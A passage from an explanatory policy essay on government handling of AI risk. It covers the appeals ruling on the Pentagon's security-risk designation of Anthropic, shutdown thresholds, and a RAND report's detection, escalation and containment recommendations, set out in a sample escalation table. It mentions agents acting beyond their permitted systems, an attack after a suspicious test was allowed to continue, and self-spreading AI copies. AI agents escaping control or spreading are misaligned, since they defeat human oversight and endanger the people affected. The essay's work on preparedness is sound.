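The government's best argument is one that Thayer (2026) makes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, which contends that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on. This argument doesn't depend on sabotage, and it is a good reason to buy from someone else. But the Pentagon could have done that without calling Anthropic a security risk, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

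The appeals court's approach could be useful against AI-operated actors because officials would not have to prove that an agent means harm. It is much less useful for telling dangerous actors from safe ones. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so nearly all developers manipulate their products in the court's sense. Since almost every actor would meet the test, the official applying it would still have to decide which ones to treat as threats.

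In April, the same court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. The judges were comparing F with M, and the result depends on which losses F includes. Trade associations told the California court that the government's actions had also disrupted other contractors, and employees of other AI companies said the actions would discourage experts from debating AI's risks openly. If counting such losses made F ten times larger, a 5 percent threshold would rise to 34 percent.

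The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work. It doesn't bar other agencies from using Anthropic's products, and Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not ruled by then.

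### From detection to containment

In both cases, officials chose a response without a published threshold for when to act. A year earlier, the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that AI companies' safety frameworks took inconsistent approaches to escalation, or passing a warning to people with more authority.

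The report treats detection, escalation and containment as connected problems. To improve detection, it recommends that governments and developers agree on what counts as loss of control and which signs to look for, and that governments share information and track computing resources. For escalation, it recommends that developers write clear protocols and practice them, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. For containment, it recommends that developers prepare rapid, flexible measures. Ordinary cybersecurity tools are essential but may not be enough.

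Escalation needs its own rules because detecting a problem doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. OpenAI's monitoring worked in June, but staff let the suspicious test continue. The attack might not have happened if staff had needed a senior manager's approval to continue any run with unexplained network activity by agents.

Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Delay can therefore raise the probability of hostility needed to justify a shutdown. Suppose a shutdown today would prevent all the harm, but a shutdown in a week would prevent only 40 percent of it because the agents will have spread. With the same costs as before, the threshold rises from 5 percent to nearly 12 percent. If the estimated chance of hostility rises from 6.6 to 11 percent over that week, a shutdown is justified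 today but not next week, even though the evidence is stronger by then. A leader who keeps waiting for better evidence may never reach the threshold.

A government can avoid some of this by deciding in advance who may do what. An escalation plan along the lines that RAND recommends might look like this:

| What someone has detected | Who decides | First measure | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
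| Agents outside their permitted systems | The operator's duty manager | Pause the agents and preserve the logs | When a second manager approves a restart |
| Agents inside another organization's systems, with no known operator | The national cyber agency's duty officer | Warn likely targets and ask AI companies to search their logs | After three days |
| Copies spreading on machines that no operator controls | A cabinet minister | Have cloud companies isolate the affected machines | After seven days |
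| Deaths, or a failed attempt at containment | The president or prime minister | Emergency powers and help from other governments | After 30 days, unless the legislature agrees to more |

The times and ranks are illustrative, and each government would have to fit them to its own laws. Officials can take the measures in the first two rows within minutes because they don't need to know whether the agents are hostile. The later measures do more damage if they are mistaken, so they need a more senior decision-maker.

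The last column matters because most leaders are reluctant to lift an emergency measure when doing so may look like admitting a false alarm. If the measure expires automatically, the leader has to produce new evidence to extend it.
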